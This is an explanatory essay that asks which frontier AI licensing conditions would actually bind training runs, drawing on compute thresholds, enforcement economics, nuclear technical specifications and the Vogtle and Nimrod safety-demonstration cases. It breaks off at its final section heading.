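# Which Frontier AI License Conditions Would Bind Training Decisions

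## What a license could require of a training run, and how to tell whether it binds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what current models can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce these models in training runs, which set a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months. If frontier AI were licensed, some part of this work would require the government's permission, which would come with conditions. A binding condition makes a firm stop, delay or change a training run that it would otherwise have carried out as planned. Under a paperwork condition, the firm files documents and trains as it had intended.

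No country has yet licensed AI training for long enough for anyone to study the results. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, which converge on four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. The most demanding bills failed. China's government does hold a veto, but over which AI products its citizens can use, according to the James Madison Institute, an advocacy think tank. The evidence on which conditions would bind training therefore comes from similar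 cases and from analogies with older licensing regimes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), for example, uses the US agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license reactors as templates.

### The decisions inside a training run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. Pre-training produces a base model and uses enormous amounts of data and computing power ("compute"). Post-training refines the base model, partly by fine-tuning it on chosen datasets and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now also go through a "mid-training" stage between the two.

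Few developers publish the details of their training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception and documents six open models from start to finish. The team pre-trained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text), then mid-trained it on about 1.9 trillion more in four steps. Next it used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions for work such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one model within minutes, and fine-tuned the result. Each stage began from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from the previous stage.

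A rule could apply at several points in this sequence. The first is when the firm decides whether and when to start training and how much compute to commit. Pre-training took most of the compute, so the K2 team settled the main design choices beforehand through small experiments. By the first week of pre-training, then, a regulator would find the design already fixed. The firm also chooses a cluster, and a rule could require one that a capable thief cannot break into. At each checkpoint, the firm decides whether to continue. It also decides what reinforcement learning to add, which shapes what the model will be good at. Finally, it decides whether to use the model internally, to write the company's code or run its experiments, before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

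Training stages can repeat. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, fine-tuned it, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on its own best outputs, and then applied more reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the frontier pipeline as a loop for this reason. A legal duty that starts "after training" therefore has no obvious start date, and a firm that wanted to postpone the duty could argue with some justification that it was still training.

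Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The final-run share was about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A license that covered only final runs would not reach most of that spending.

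### Compute thresholds as a way of saying who is covered

Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those abilities only once the model exists. A firm can estimate compute before training begins. The common American threshold is 10^26 operations. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add a revenue test of $500 million a year, while the EU puts its heaviest duties on models above 10^25 operations and lets its AI Office designate smaller ones.

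The threshold only determines who must comply. It can still have unintended effects on training, since a firm might stop a run just below it or split the work into pieces that each fall below it. The text of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) prevents this splitting by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. It also covers a developer that has only begun a run that would cross the threshold, which is necessary for a rule to apply before the model is finished.

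A harder problem is that compute tracks ability loosely. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), pre-training and mid-training the largest *K2-Horizon* model took roughly 2.4 × 10^24 operations. That is about a fortieth of the American threshold and a quarter of the European one, yet the model beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use. This result supports the advice of LawAI, a legal research institute, that compute makes a good initial filter and works best alongside tests of what a model can do, though one benchmark does not make this a frontier model. A Senate bill that Biometric Update describes would make correction slow, because the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

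### Why a rule on release can miss training

In summer 2026, the US government exerted considerable control over frontier AI models without regulating how they were trained. Under the June order, federal officials may review a model for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees to take part, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it could not launch the model more widely until the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, while a White House official denied approving releases in a CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The disagreement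 makes little difference to training, because the models in dispute already existed and the government's demands concerned who could use them.

A release rule can reach back into training by two routes. One is money, because a firm will not train what it cannot sell. Suppose a run costs C, the finished model would earn V in sales, the chance of permission to sell it is q, and the model is worth I to the company internally. The firm goes ahead if

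qV + I > C.

The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Suppose C is $500 million and, purely for illustration, V is $10 billion. Even with no internal value, the firm would give up the run only if the chance of permission fell below 5 percent. A month's review would barely change this calculation. If the internal value, I, exceeds C on its own, even a total ban on sale would not stop the run. That case is now plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, with a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals.

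The other route is to require the developer to train differently. Belfield suggests that a regulator who finds a model unsafe when reviewing it for release could require more fine-tuning on different data. That would change training directly, but only in its last stages, and only if the firm still wanted to release the model.

### Five questions to put to any condition

1. Must a fact about the model or the cluster be true, or must a document exist? "No outsider can copy the weights" is a fact about a cluster. "The developer has published a security plan" is satisfied by a plan, good or bad. Some documents fall in between: a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, works like a factual condition if somebody may reject it for being wrong, and like paperwork if nobody may.

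2. Who decides whether the developer has met it? The candidates are the developer, an auditor whom the developer pays, a government agency and a court. The leading House draft of 2026 relies on private audits after training and gives no agency a veto, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

3. If nobody has decided, does work go on or stop? Under prior approval, an activity is unlawful until a regulator says yes, so silence stops it. Under a power to issue suspension orders, silence lets it continue. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a version of the stricter default in hardware: chips that perform very large training runs only with a time-limited cryptographic license, so that an authority can end the work by declining to renew. The default also determines what a weak regulator means in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology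 (2026) wrote of one proposed federal gate that it "binds in proportion to" the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. That holds where unreviewed models go ahead. Where they must wait, an understaffed agency binds harder, and it holds up safe runs along with dangerous ones.

4. Does the condition attach before, during or after training? Before training, the firm has spent least and is easiest to stop, but nobody can yet test the model. During training there are checkpoints to test, and also weights to steal. After training the evidence is best and the run is over. Belfield sketches a gradual tightening at the early end, from notifying the government of a planned run, to submitting a risk assessment, to needing approval.

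5. Does breach cost more than waiting? A condition can be factual, independently judged and attached early, and still fail because a firm finds it cheaper to break.

### A worked example: the fine against the delay

The following calculation is illustrative and describes no actual case. A firm values each day of training progress at D. If it trains in breach of its license it faces a fine of F per day, with probability p that the government enforces it. The expected fine is pF, and a firm that cares only about money keeps training if

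pF < D.

The fine binds only when p is greater than D/F, so a fine smaller than D cannot bind even when enforcement is certain.

Published figures give three rough values for D. The lowest counts only the hardware time of a single run, which is $5 million a day for a run that costs $500 million and lasts 100 days. The second is Anthropic's whole compute bill, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $62 million a day. This overstates the cost of idle training chips, since much of the bill pays for serving customers, but a pause would save little of it because 70 percent of the company's large compute contracts, by value, are non-cancellable. The highest is revenue. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion that quarter, or about $127 million a day, and Fortune (2026) reported an annual rate of over $40 billion for OpenAI,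 or about $110 million a day.

| Value of a day's progress (D) | Fine of $1 million a day | Fine of $10 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (one run's hardware) | Never binds | Binds if p is above 50% |
| $62 million (whole compute bill) | Never binds | Never binds |
| $127 million (revenue) | Never binds | Never binds |

It is uncertain which row is closest to the truth. Revenue seems to overstate the loss from a delay, because existing models keep selling while the next one is held back, but it may understate the loss for a firm that believes a few weeks' lead will decide the market. The larger fine could bind only in the first row, and only if enforcement is more likely than not.

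A fixed fine also becomes a weaker deterrent as a firm's revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1.163 billion, or a little over $6 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A $10 million daily fine would have exceeded that, but a year later it came to less than a tenth of a day's revenue. The smaller fine in the table is realistic, since Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports a proposed ceiling of $1 million per violation per day. Training can also finish before a regulator acts. All the post-training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model took 13.3 days, so a firm paying $1 million a day throughout would owe about $13 million and could have its finished weights before the first hearing.

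All of this assumes that the firm may keep training if it pays. An injunction, a court's order to stop, removes that option. A firm that defies one is in contempt, and the judge can raise the penalty until the firm obeys, or jail the people responsible, so F no longer has a fixed value for the firm to compare with D. Criminal liability puts the penalty on individuals. The company gains D from another day of training, but the executive who approves it risks prison, so even a small p may be enough to deter them. Neither remedy works on a run the authorities do not know about, and an injunction issued after pre-training can stop only the remaining stages.

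Suspending the license has a further advantage over a fine, because the penalty and the gain are both measured in days. If a breach gains the firm k days of progress and leads, with probability p, to a suspension of N days, the firm does better to comply whenever pN is greater than k. D drops out of the comparison, so the result is the same however much money the firm makes in a day. For example, if two weeks of unlawful post-training risked a 180-day suspension, the firm would do better to comply at any chance of enforcement above about 8 percent.

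## Nuclear technical specifications: limits that shut reactors down

The license of an American nuclear power plant contains conditions that can require a shutdown without an official's decision, unlike a suspension, which takes effect only after an official has found a breach and decided how to respond. An appendix called the technical specifications lists the equipment and readings a reactor must have in order to run, and how many hours operators have to shut it down if something on the list fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, counts this appendix among its legally binding requirements, along with regulations and orders. Operators who run a reactor past a limit are in breach whether or not an inspector has noticed.

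### Stop conditions and filing duties in one rule

The governing rule is *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of the nuclear regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. It dates from 1968 and sets out six main categories of specifications for a working reactor. The applicant drafts them, and the NRC can add more.

Safety limits bound important process variables, such as temperature and pressure, to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down without waiting for an order, notify the NRC and work out the cause. The reactor then stays off until the NRC authorizes a restart.

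Limiting safety system settings are the points at which automatic protective devices act. The operator must choose them so that the devices correct the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. If a device turns out not to work, the operator need only take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown.

Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum working equipment or performance that safe running requires. When a reactor falls below one, the operator must shut it down or follow whatever remedy the specifications allow. Since 1995 the rule has given four criteria for what needs such a condition:

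- instruments that detect serious degradation of the boundary holding in the reactor's coolant
- any variable, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point
- equipment that the accident analysis relies on to limit the damage
- anything that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety

Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is meeting its limits. Design features are materials and layouts that would significantly affect safety if the operator changed them. Administrative controls cover the company's organization, procedures, record-keeping, audits and reports.

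One rule, with one legal status, covers both an order to stop a reactor and a duty to keep files. Both appear in the paragraph on limiting conditions, which requires a shutdown and then requires power plants to keep certain records for three years. A proposal to give AI developers "technical specifications" is therefore vague until the drafters list the categories. A law that borrowed only the administrative controls would impose only paperwork, even though people associate the name with reactor shutdowns.

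The applicant must summarize the reasons for each specification, but those reasons do not become part of the license. This makes the limits harder to dispute, because an operator who thinks a limit's purpose is already satisfied in some other way must still meet the limit or ask the NRC to amend it.

### The accumulator example

Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, works through an example from the standard specifications for a Westinghouse reactor: the accumulators. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. The accumulators are four metal tanks partly full of water containing boron, which suppresses the chain reaction. Pressurized nitrogen fills the rest of each tank. In certain accidents, the nitrogen pushes the water into the reactor vessel, which cools the core while other emergency systems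 start up. The reactor needs all four tanks when it is producing power.

| Fault | Time allowed for repair | If the repair fails | Longest operation after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boron concentration in one tank | 72 hours | Shut down within 6 hours | 78 hours |
| Any other fault in one tank | 24 hours | Shut down within 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Two or more tanks unavailable | None | Shut down within 7 hours | 7 hours |

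Surveillance tests determine when these time limits start. At least every 12 hours, operators must check that each tank's valve is open and that the tank holds between 7,853 and 8,171 gallons. They must check the boron concentration at least every 31 days, and within 6 hours after adding water. The nitrogen pressure must stay between 385 and 481 pounds per square inch.

The clock starts only when somebody discovers the fault, so the time between tests adds to the time a reactor can run with a broken tank. A valve that closes just after a check could go unnoticed for 12 hours, so the reactor could run for 42 hours before it had to be off. A boron fault could last 31 days plus 78 hours, or about 34 days, so for boron the interval between tests matters far more than the repair time.

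Lochbaum treats the time limits as a rough ranking of importance. Boron gets the longest repair time, so it is probably the least urgent of the accumulator's properties. A plant may also run for 24 hours without any working atmospheric dump valves, the three valves that release steam when its pressure rises too high, but it must shut down within 7 hours if two accumulators are out of service.

Technical specifications cannot list every combination of failures. NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all plants, asked them to adopt a general clause that makes shutdown the default when failures go beyond the listed ones. Under the version for pressurized water reactors, operators have 1 hour to halt the chain reaction, 6 more to begin cooling the plant, and another 30 to bring it to cold shutdown.

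### How a safety analysis produces a limit

The specifications must come from the plant's safety analysis report, in which the applicant calculates how the reactor would behave in a set of accidents. The NRC reviews this report before the plant may load fuel. If a license designates no technical specifications, then under the rule the entire report counts as the specifications, so an operator gains nothing by leaving the limits vague.

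For the accumulators, engineers assume that a coolant pipe breaks and one tank empties through the break. They calculate that water from the other three would partly cover the core before much of the cladding, the metal around the fuel, could melt. The plant therefore needs four tanks.

The analysis must satisfy four requirements for the core. The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F, and oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of its thickness. Hydrogen production must stay below 1 percent of what would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool. If fewer than three tanks discharged, the plant could violate these requirements. Calculations therefore link the minimum of 7,853 gallons in a tank to the amount of water reaching the core, the temperature of the cladding, and whether a barrier against radioactivity survives.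 Each step involves heat and fluid flow, which engineers can measure.

The repair periods have a weaker basis. The NRC explains that the standard specifications preserve the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work after any one of its components fails. A repair period temporarily relaxes that criterion. If one accumulator is out of service and a pipe breaks, only two accumulators are left to cool the core, one fewer than the analysis requires. The reactor may run with one accumulator out for up to a day, a risk that is tolerable mainly because a pipe break in that time is very unlikely. The length of the repair period is based on engineering judgment, typical repair times and, in some cases, risk calculations, according to the enforcement manual in NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023).

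A regulator in another field could copy that part without a physical theory, because people can agree on a reasonable time to fix something. It is much harder to decide by judgment alone which equipment matters and how much of it is enough.

### What the limits stopped

Plants must report within four hours any shutdown that their technical specifications require, according to NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. This requirement would stay, but Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the commissioners to drop six other reporting duties as redundant, unimportant to safety or not urgent.

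The resulting notices describe some fairly ordinary equipment trouble. The NRC (2010) listed a required shutdown at Wolf Creek in Kansas that October. The NRC (2011) listed one at Salem in New Jersey, where coolant was leaking at more than 10 gallons a minute. NRC's *Preliminary Notification (PN) Reports for 2014* (2014) include one at Millstone 2 in Connecticut, which stayed off for more than 72 hours because of a single auxiliary feedwater pump. These cases show that the limits stop reactors that would otherwise have kept running, but not how often this happens.

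A better-known count instead covers outages of a year or more. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006) found that 38 American reactors had such outages in the 27 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and seven of them had two, for a total of 45. The summary describes all 45 as time spent restoring safety margins, but the list of individual outages attributes 34 to an accumulation of faults across the plant, 10 to the replacement or repair of large components, and one to damage from an accident.

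Technical specifications did not impose all of these outages. Lochbaum sorted them by cause and did not count how many were compulsory, but the case histories include several in which the owner acted first. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority hired a company to check its Sequoyah plant ahead of an NRC audit, and the results were so bad that it voluntarily shut down both reactors. Florida Power & Light took Turkey Point 3 offline in 1981 to replace its steam generators. An NRC inspection did prompt the 1997 shutdown of both reactors at the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan.

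The NRC had more influence over when a reactor restarted. At Sequoyah, it rejected the owner's attempt to limit repairs to the original problem. When the owner declined to hire an independent reviewer, the agency sent its own team, which found more than 60 problems in a single system. Sequoyah's two reactors stayed shut for 2.7 and 3.2 years. The NRC also kept the Salem reactors shut in the 1990s until it was satisfied that the owner had corrected 43 technical problems. It had known about 38 of them before the outage began, in two cases for nearly seven years, but had let the reactors keep running.

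Lochbaum estimated that the 51 outages lasting a year or more since 1966 lost nearly $82 billion in revenue, in 2005 dollars, over about 135 reactor-years, or roughly $1.7 million for each day a reactor stood idle. He concluded that the NRC let plants deteriorate for too long, and the Salem case supports him. But the same record shows that a licensing system can keep a very profitable machine switched off for years, at least once it has stopped.

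### Permission to keep running

If a plant is about to break a limiting condition and shutting down would bring no safety benefit, its owner can request a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the limit for a short time.

The enforcement manual makes a notice of enforcement discretion hard to obtain. The owner must show that a license amendment, even an emergency one, could not solve the problem in time and that the situation was not reasonably avoidable. Routine maintenance does not qualify, and an owner who watched a component decline and waited for it to break may be refused for poor planning. Compensating measures, such as postponing other maintenance, must also prevent any net increase in risk. According to NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, the breach remains a violation, and the agency will normally still take action over any earlier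 violations that caused it.

NRC's *Information Collection* (2023) estimates that four owners a year request a waiver, each spending about 150 hours on the request. That figure counts requests, not approvals, but it suggests that waivers are too rare to make the rule ineffective.

The NRC measures the added risk with a simple formula. Let B be the yearly frequency of core damage with everything working, E the frequency with the broken equipment out of service, and T the extra time requested, in years. The added probability of core damage is

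(E − B) × T.

Suppose a fault raises the frequency from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. Three more days of operation would add a probability of about 0.00000074, or roughly 1 in 1.4 million. The same arithmetic can justify a permanently longer repair time. The regulator picks an acceptable increase in probability and divides it by E − B to get the number of hours. Repair times based on such calculations are called risk-informed.

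The case for relief rests partly on safety. The NRC regards full power and cold shutdown as a reactor's two safest states, and moving between them can add risk. This problem came up in February 1982, when McGuire 1 in North Carolina lost the pumps that inject water at high pressure. Its specifications required a fairly rapid shutdown, during which the plant might have needed those pumps.

NRC's *Issue 59* tries to calculate which choice is safer, using a boiling water reactor with both of its backup injection systems broken. In either case the danger is a loss of feedwater, the reactor's normal water supply. The analysis puts the chance that a shutdown will trigger such a loss at 0.0025. A reactor that keeps running loses feedwater 0.58 times a year on average, so over a repair lasting t days the chance is about 0.0016t. Continuing is safer if

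0.0016t < 0.0025,

or when the repair takes less than about 1.6 days. The core-melt frequencies in the analysis follow the same pattern. Before a final scaling that affects every figure equally, shutting down comes out at 3.5 per million reactor-years. Continuing comes out at 2.2 for a one-day repair, 3.2 for a day and a half, and 4.3 for two days.

The NRC acknowledged that the answer depends heavily on its assumptions, and a single rounding is enough to change it. The analysts got the 0.0025 by dividing a frequency of 0.07 a year by 12 shutdowns a year, rounding the result from 0.0058 up to 0.01, and dividing that by four. Without the rounding, the chance is about 0.0015, the break-even point falls to 22 hours, and an immediate shutdown would have been slightly safer than a one-day repair. The agency did not pursue new limits for such cases. It relied mostly on a rule that lets operators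 depart from their specifications in an emergency but requires them to tell the NRC within an hour.

Financial pressure on a reactor's owner has also led the NRC to relax its requirements. In August 1982 the NRC ordered the owner of San Onofre 1, which stood near active faults in California, to strengthen equipment against earthquakes before restarting the reactor. In 1984 the state's utility commission ruled that customers would stop paying for the plant unless it was running by the end of the year. The owner lobbied the NRC, which let the reactor restart without meeting the order. Lochbaum calls the decision deplorable and reports that the agency's general counsel doubted it would survive an appeal.

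Operating limits may soon become more flexible. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let applicants offer alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure, dose and the like. Owners could also use risk calculations to show that a change to a plant needs no prior approval. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks". Operating limits come from safety analyses, so they could loosen if applicants can meet looser criteria in those analyses.

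### Davis-Besse and the damage nobody had found

The time limit for a repair starts only when somebody finds the fault. In March 2001, NRC inspectors gave high marks to the corrective action program at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the plant's system for finding and fixing its own faults. About a year later, workers discovered serious degradation of the reactor vessel head, the lid of the vessel that contains the core. The reactor had stopped on February 16, 2002, and did not return to service until March 16, 2004.

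The lid is part of the boundary that holds in the coolant. The first criterion for a limiting condition concerns degradation of that boundary, so the rule already addressed this type of damage, and the weakness was in detecting it. When the NRC inspected the corrective action program again, it recorded 29 violations. Lochbaum argues that the program had been just as bad in 2001 and that only the agency's opinion of it had changed.

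Other plants followed the same pattern. In the three years before the Cook reactors shut down, inspectors recorded fewer than one violation every two weeks. In the first months of the outage they found nearly one every other day, and most of the faults had existed for years. After the NRC put Florida's Crystal River 3 on a list of troubled plants in January 1997, workers found dozens of problems, most dating from the plant's startup 20 years earlier. Lochbaum estimates that inspectors audit only about 5 percent of what goes on at a plant.

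People find more when they search harder, and a plant in a long outage is searched very thoroughly. The accumulator checks still seem less exposed to this problem, because whether a tank holds 7,853 gallons is a question of fact. When the test was a general judgment of whether a plant was well run, inspectors tended to confirm what they already believed.

### A training run with technical specifications

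The following conditions are invented to show how the reactor rule might translate to AI. Suppose a developer is training a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes.

*Safety limit.* If any checkpoint completes more than 30 percent of a fixed set of network-intrusion tasks without human help, the developer must stop training and may not resume until the regulator authorizes it.

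*Limiting condition for operation.* Two independent monitors must watch all data leaving the cluster. If one fails, the developer has 24 hours to restore it. If it is not restored by then, the developer has 6 more hours to pause the run and disconnect the cluster from outside networks. If both monitors fail, the developer must pause the run and disconnect the cluster within 1 hour.

As a surveillance test, staff try every 12 hours to send out a harmless file that resembles a piece of the weights, and each monitor must block it.

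An engineer could derive the numbers for the monitors in much the same way as those for the accumulators. If the cluster's outside connection carries 100 gigabytes an hour, a thief needs 20 hours to copy the weights. In the worst case, both monitors fail just after a test, staff notice at the next test 12 hours later, and disconnection takes another hour. That gives the thief 13 hours, which is not enough. A cautious analyst would assume that the thief compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, just as the reactor engineers assume that one tank is lost through the break. Copying then takes 5 hours, so staff need to test about every 3 hours instead of every 12. The calculation is crude and leaves out other routes, such as an employee with a hard drive, but it links a measurement to a harm, and the developer and the regulator could both check it.

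This analysis, however, gives little reason to stop training. Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction, and the heat left in the fuel declines. But pausing a training run leaves the weights on disk, where they are just as useful to a thief. Disconnecting the cluster protects them, so a developer could reasonably ask to keep training offline. The limiting condition would then delay the run only if the work depended on outside connections.

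The safety limit would stop the run, but no comparable analysis supports the 30 percent figure. The regulator would need to know how a score on the tasks translates into success against real networks, how likely someone is to use the model that way, and how much damage would follow. No equation connects these steps, even if the test measures the model's ability accurately, which is also difficult. The right figure might be 10 percent or 60 percent. The regulator would also struggle to set a warning level below the limit, the equivalent of a limiting safety system setting, because that requires forecasting how much the score could rise between checkpoints. The reactor rule also accepts operating experience as a basis for limits, but for AI that experience offers little help so far, whereas *Issue 59* could draw on 39 losses of feedwater in 66 reactor-years.

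A regulator could still choose 30 percent as a precaution, and the limit would bind. The missing analysis would matter most when the developer asked for relief. A reactor's owner has to show that running past a limit adds no net risk, and the NRC can check the calculation. An AI developer could hardly argue that pausing was dangerous, since it can save a checkpoint and resume later. It would probably argue that the limit was too low and that the model was harmless at 31 percent. Neither side could calculate whether that was true, and the developer would lose money every day until the regulator decided.

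## Proving safety before starting: Vogtle, the Nimrod aircraft and AI training runs

Technical specifications govern a reactor that is already running. Before a new American plant can start, its owner must show that the plant meets the terms of its license, and the NRC must agree. Supporters of AI licensing have proposed a similar affirmative demonstration of safety for training runs, usually in the form of a safety case. Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other dangerous industries later adopted them.

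Demands to prove safety have had very different results. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, workers had to repair a new reactor's wiring before it could start. For Britain's Nimrod aircraft, the demand led to four years of paperwork. A fire later killed 14 people, and the risk should have been identified in that paperwork.

### The gate before fuel loading at Vogtle

Southern Nuclear built two reactors at Vogtle, Units 3 and 4, under combined licenses, which cover both construction and operation. Each license lists inspections, tests and analyses, along with the criteria for passing them. Under section 52.103(g) of the nuclear regulations, the company could not load fuel into either reactor until the NRC found that it met every criterion.

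Unit 3 had 398 of these items, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). Southern Nuclear completed its submissions on July 29, 2022, and the NRC made its finding five days later, on August 3. The gap was short partly because the company had been submitting items for years, and only four remained in late June, according to World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load*. The NRC (2022) announced that Unit 3 was the first reactor to reach this point under a combined license. The notice in the Federal Register (2022) explains that the NRC's staff relied mainly on the company's notifications and on their own inspections.

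Most of this process consisted of filing documents. The best evidence of whether it also affected construction is what happened when work on Unit 3's electrical cables fell short. A single fire could disable a reactor's duplicate safety systems if it burned through both sets of cables, so builders have to keep them apart. The specification required at least 1 inch between safety cables and ordinary ones inside Unit 3's switchgear cabinets.

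NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), a special inspection report, describes how this went wrong. In November and December 2020, Southern Nuclear's staff filed 57 internal reports about cable separation. On March 18, 2021, the company ordered work to stop. It investigated and blamed a culture in which people neither followed nor enforced standards for electrical work. In 26 cases, its quality inspectors had reviewed a finished installation and missed the faults. The company eventually reported about 600 instances of inadequate separation, according to WABE's *Nuclear Regulators Up Scrutiny Of Plant Vogtle, Citing Issues*.

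NRC inspectors spent two weeks at the site that summer and cited Southern Nuclear for cables that were too close together inside the cabinets. Four days after they finished, the company extended its own search to wiring in panels and cabinets. It also planned to check every room in the containment and auxiliary buildings. To reach some of the faults, workers had to put up scaffolding and lift the covers off cable trays. They fitted clamps to hold some cables apart. The NRC later referred to "extensive rework". When it checked the repairs, it found that the company had no process for verifying that workers had fixed every separation fault inside a panel.

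Southern Nuclear had found the first faults itself, and federal quality rules would have required it to correct them anyway. Requiring proof before fuel loading still seems to have made a difference. According to Utility Dive, the NRC said it would not authorize fuel loading until the cable repairs were complete. NRC inspectors recorded that the company planned the final room-by-room checks to satisfy the license criteria. Georgia Power pushed back the start dates of both reactors by several months as the findings came out, according to ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*, although the cables may account for only part of that delay.

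Requiring proof of safety before startup did not prevent bad work at Vogtle. In December 2020, Southern Nuclear's quality staff named damage to safety equipment from careless installation as their top concern, but they did not issue a formal finding until March. NRC inspectors also found wrongly installed fasteners in Unit 4. The NRC could wait because a reactor without fuel poses no immediate danger.

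### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On September 2, 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refueling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The danger came from the original duct and from two later modifications, in about 1979 and 1989.

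From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft so that engineers would find catastrophic hazards before an accident. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the Nimrod team missed the hazard that led to the loss of XV230.

BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed.

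Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew.

BAE never finished assessing the hazards on its list. It left 40 percent of them "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry had put a fairly junior person in charge, and its team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. Afterwards the ministry's team reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and classed one of them, H73, as "tolerable".

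Several statements in the safety case were simply false. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* now uses them as a warning to others:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
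| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | Some sections had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, the aircraft on operations had about one such leak every two weeks |

Crew members or mechanics could have corrected much of this table from memory. There were also records to consult from earlier flights in which fuel had escaped during refueling and run back into the fuselage.

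The ministry's team was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes an order for the ministry's logistics organization to cut costs by 20 percent in about five years. Reorganizations removed a level of supervision above the Nimrod team's leader, who told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned".

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable. He recommended that the ministry write them itself, keep them short and give mechanics and aircrew a major role. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", since a team that sets out to prove an aircraft safe tends to conclude that it is.

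### Why one demonstration bound and the other did not

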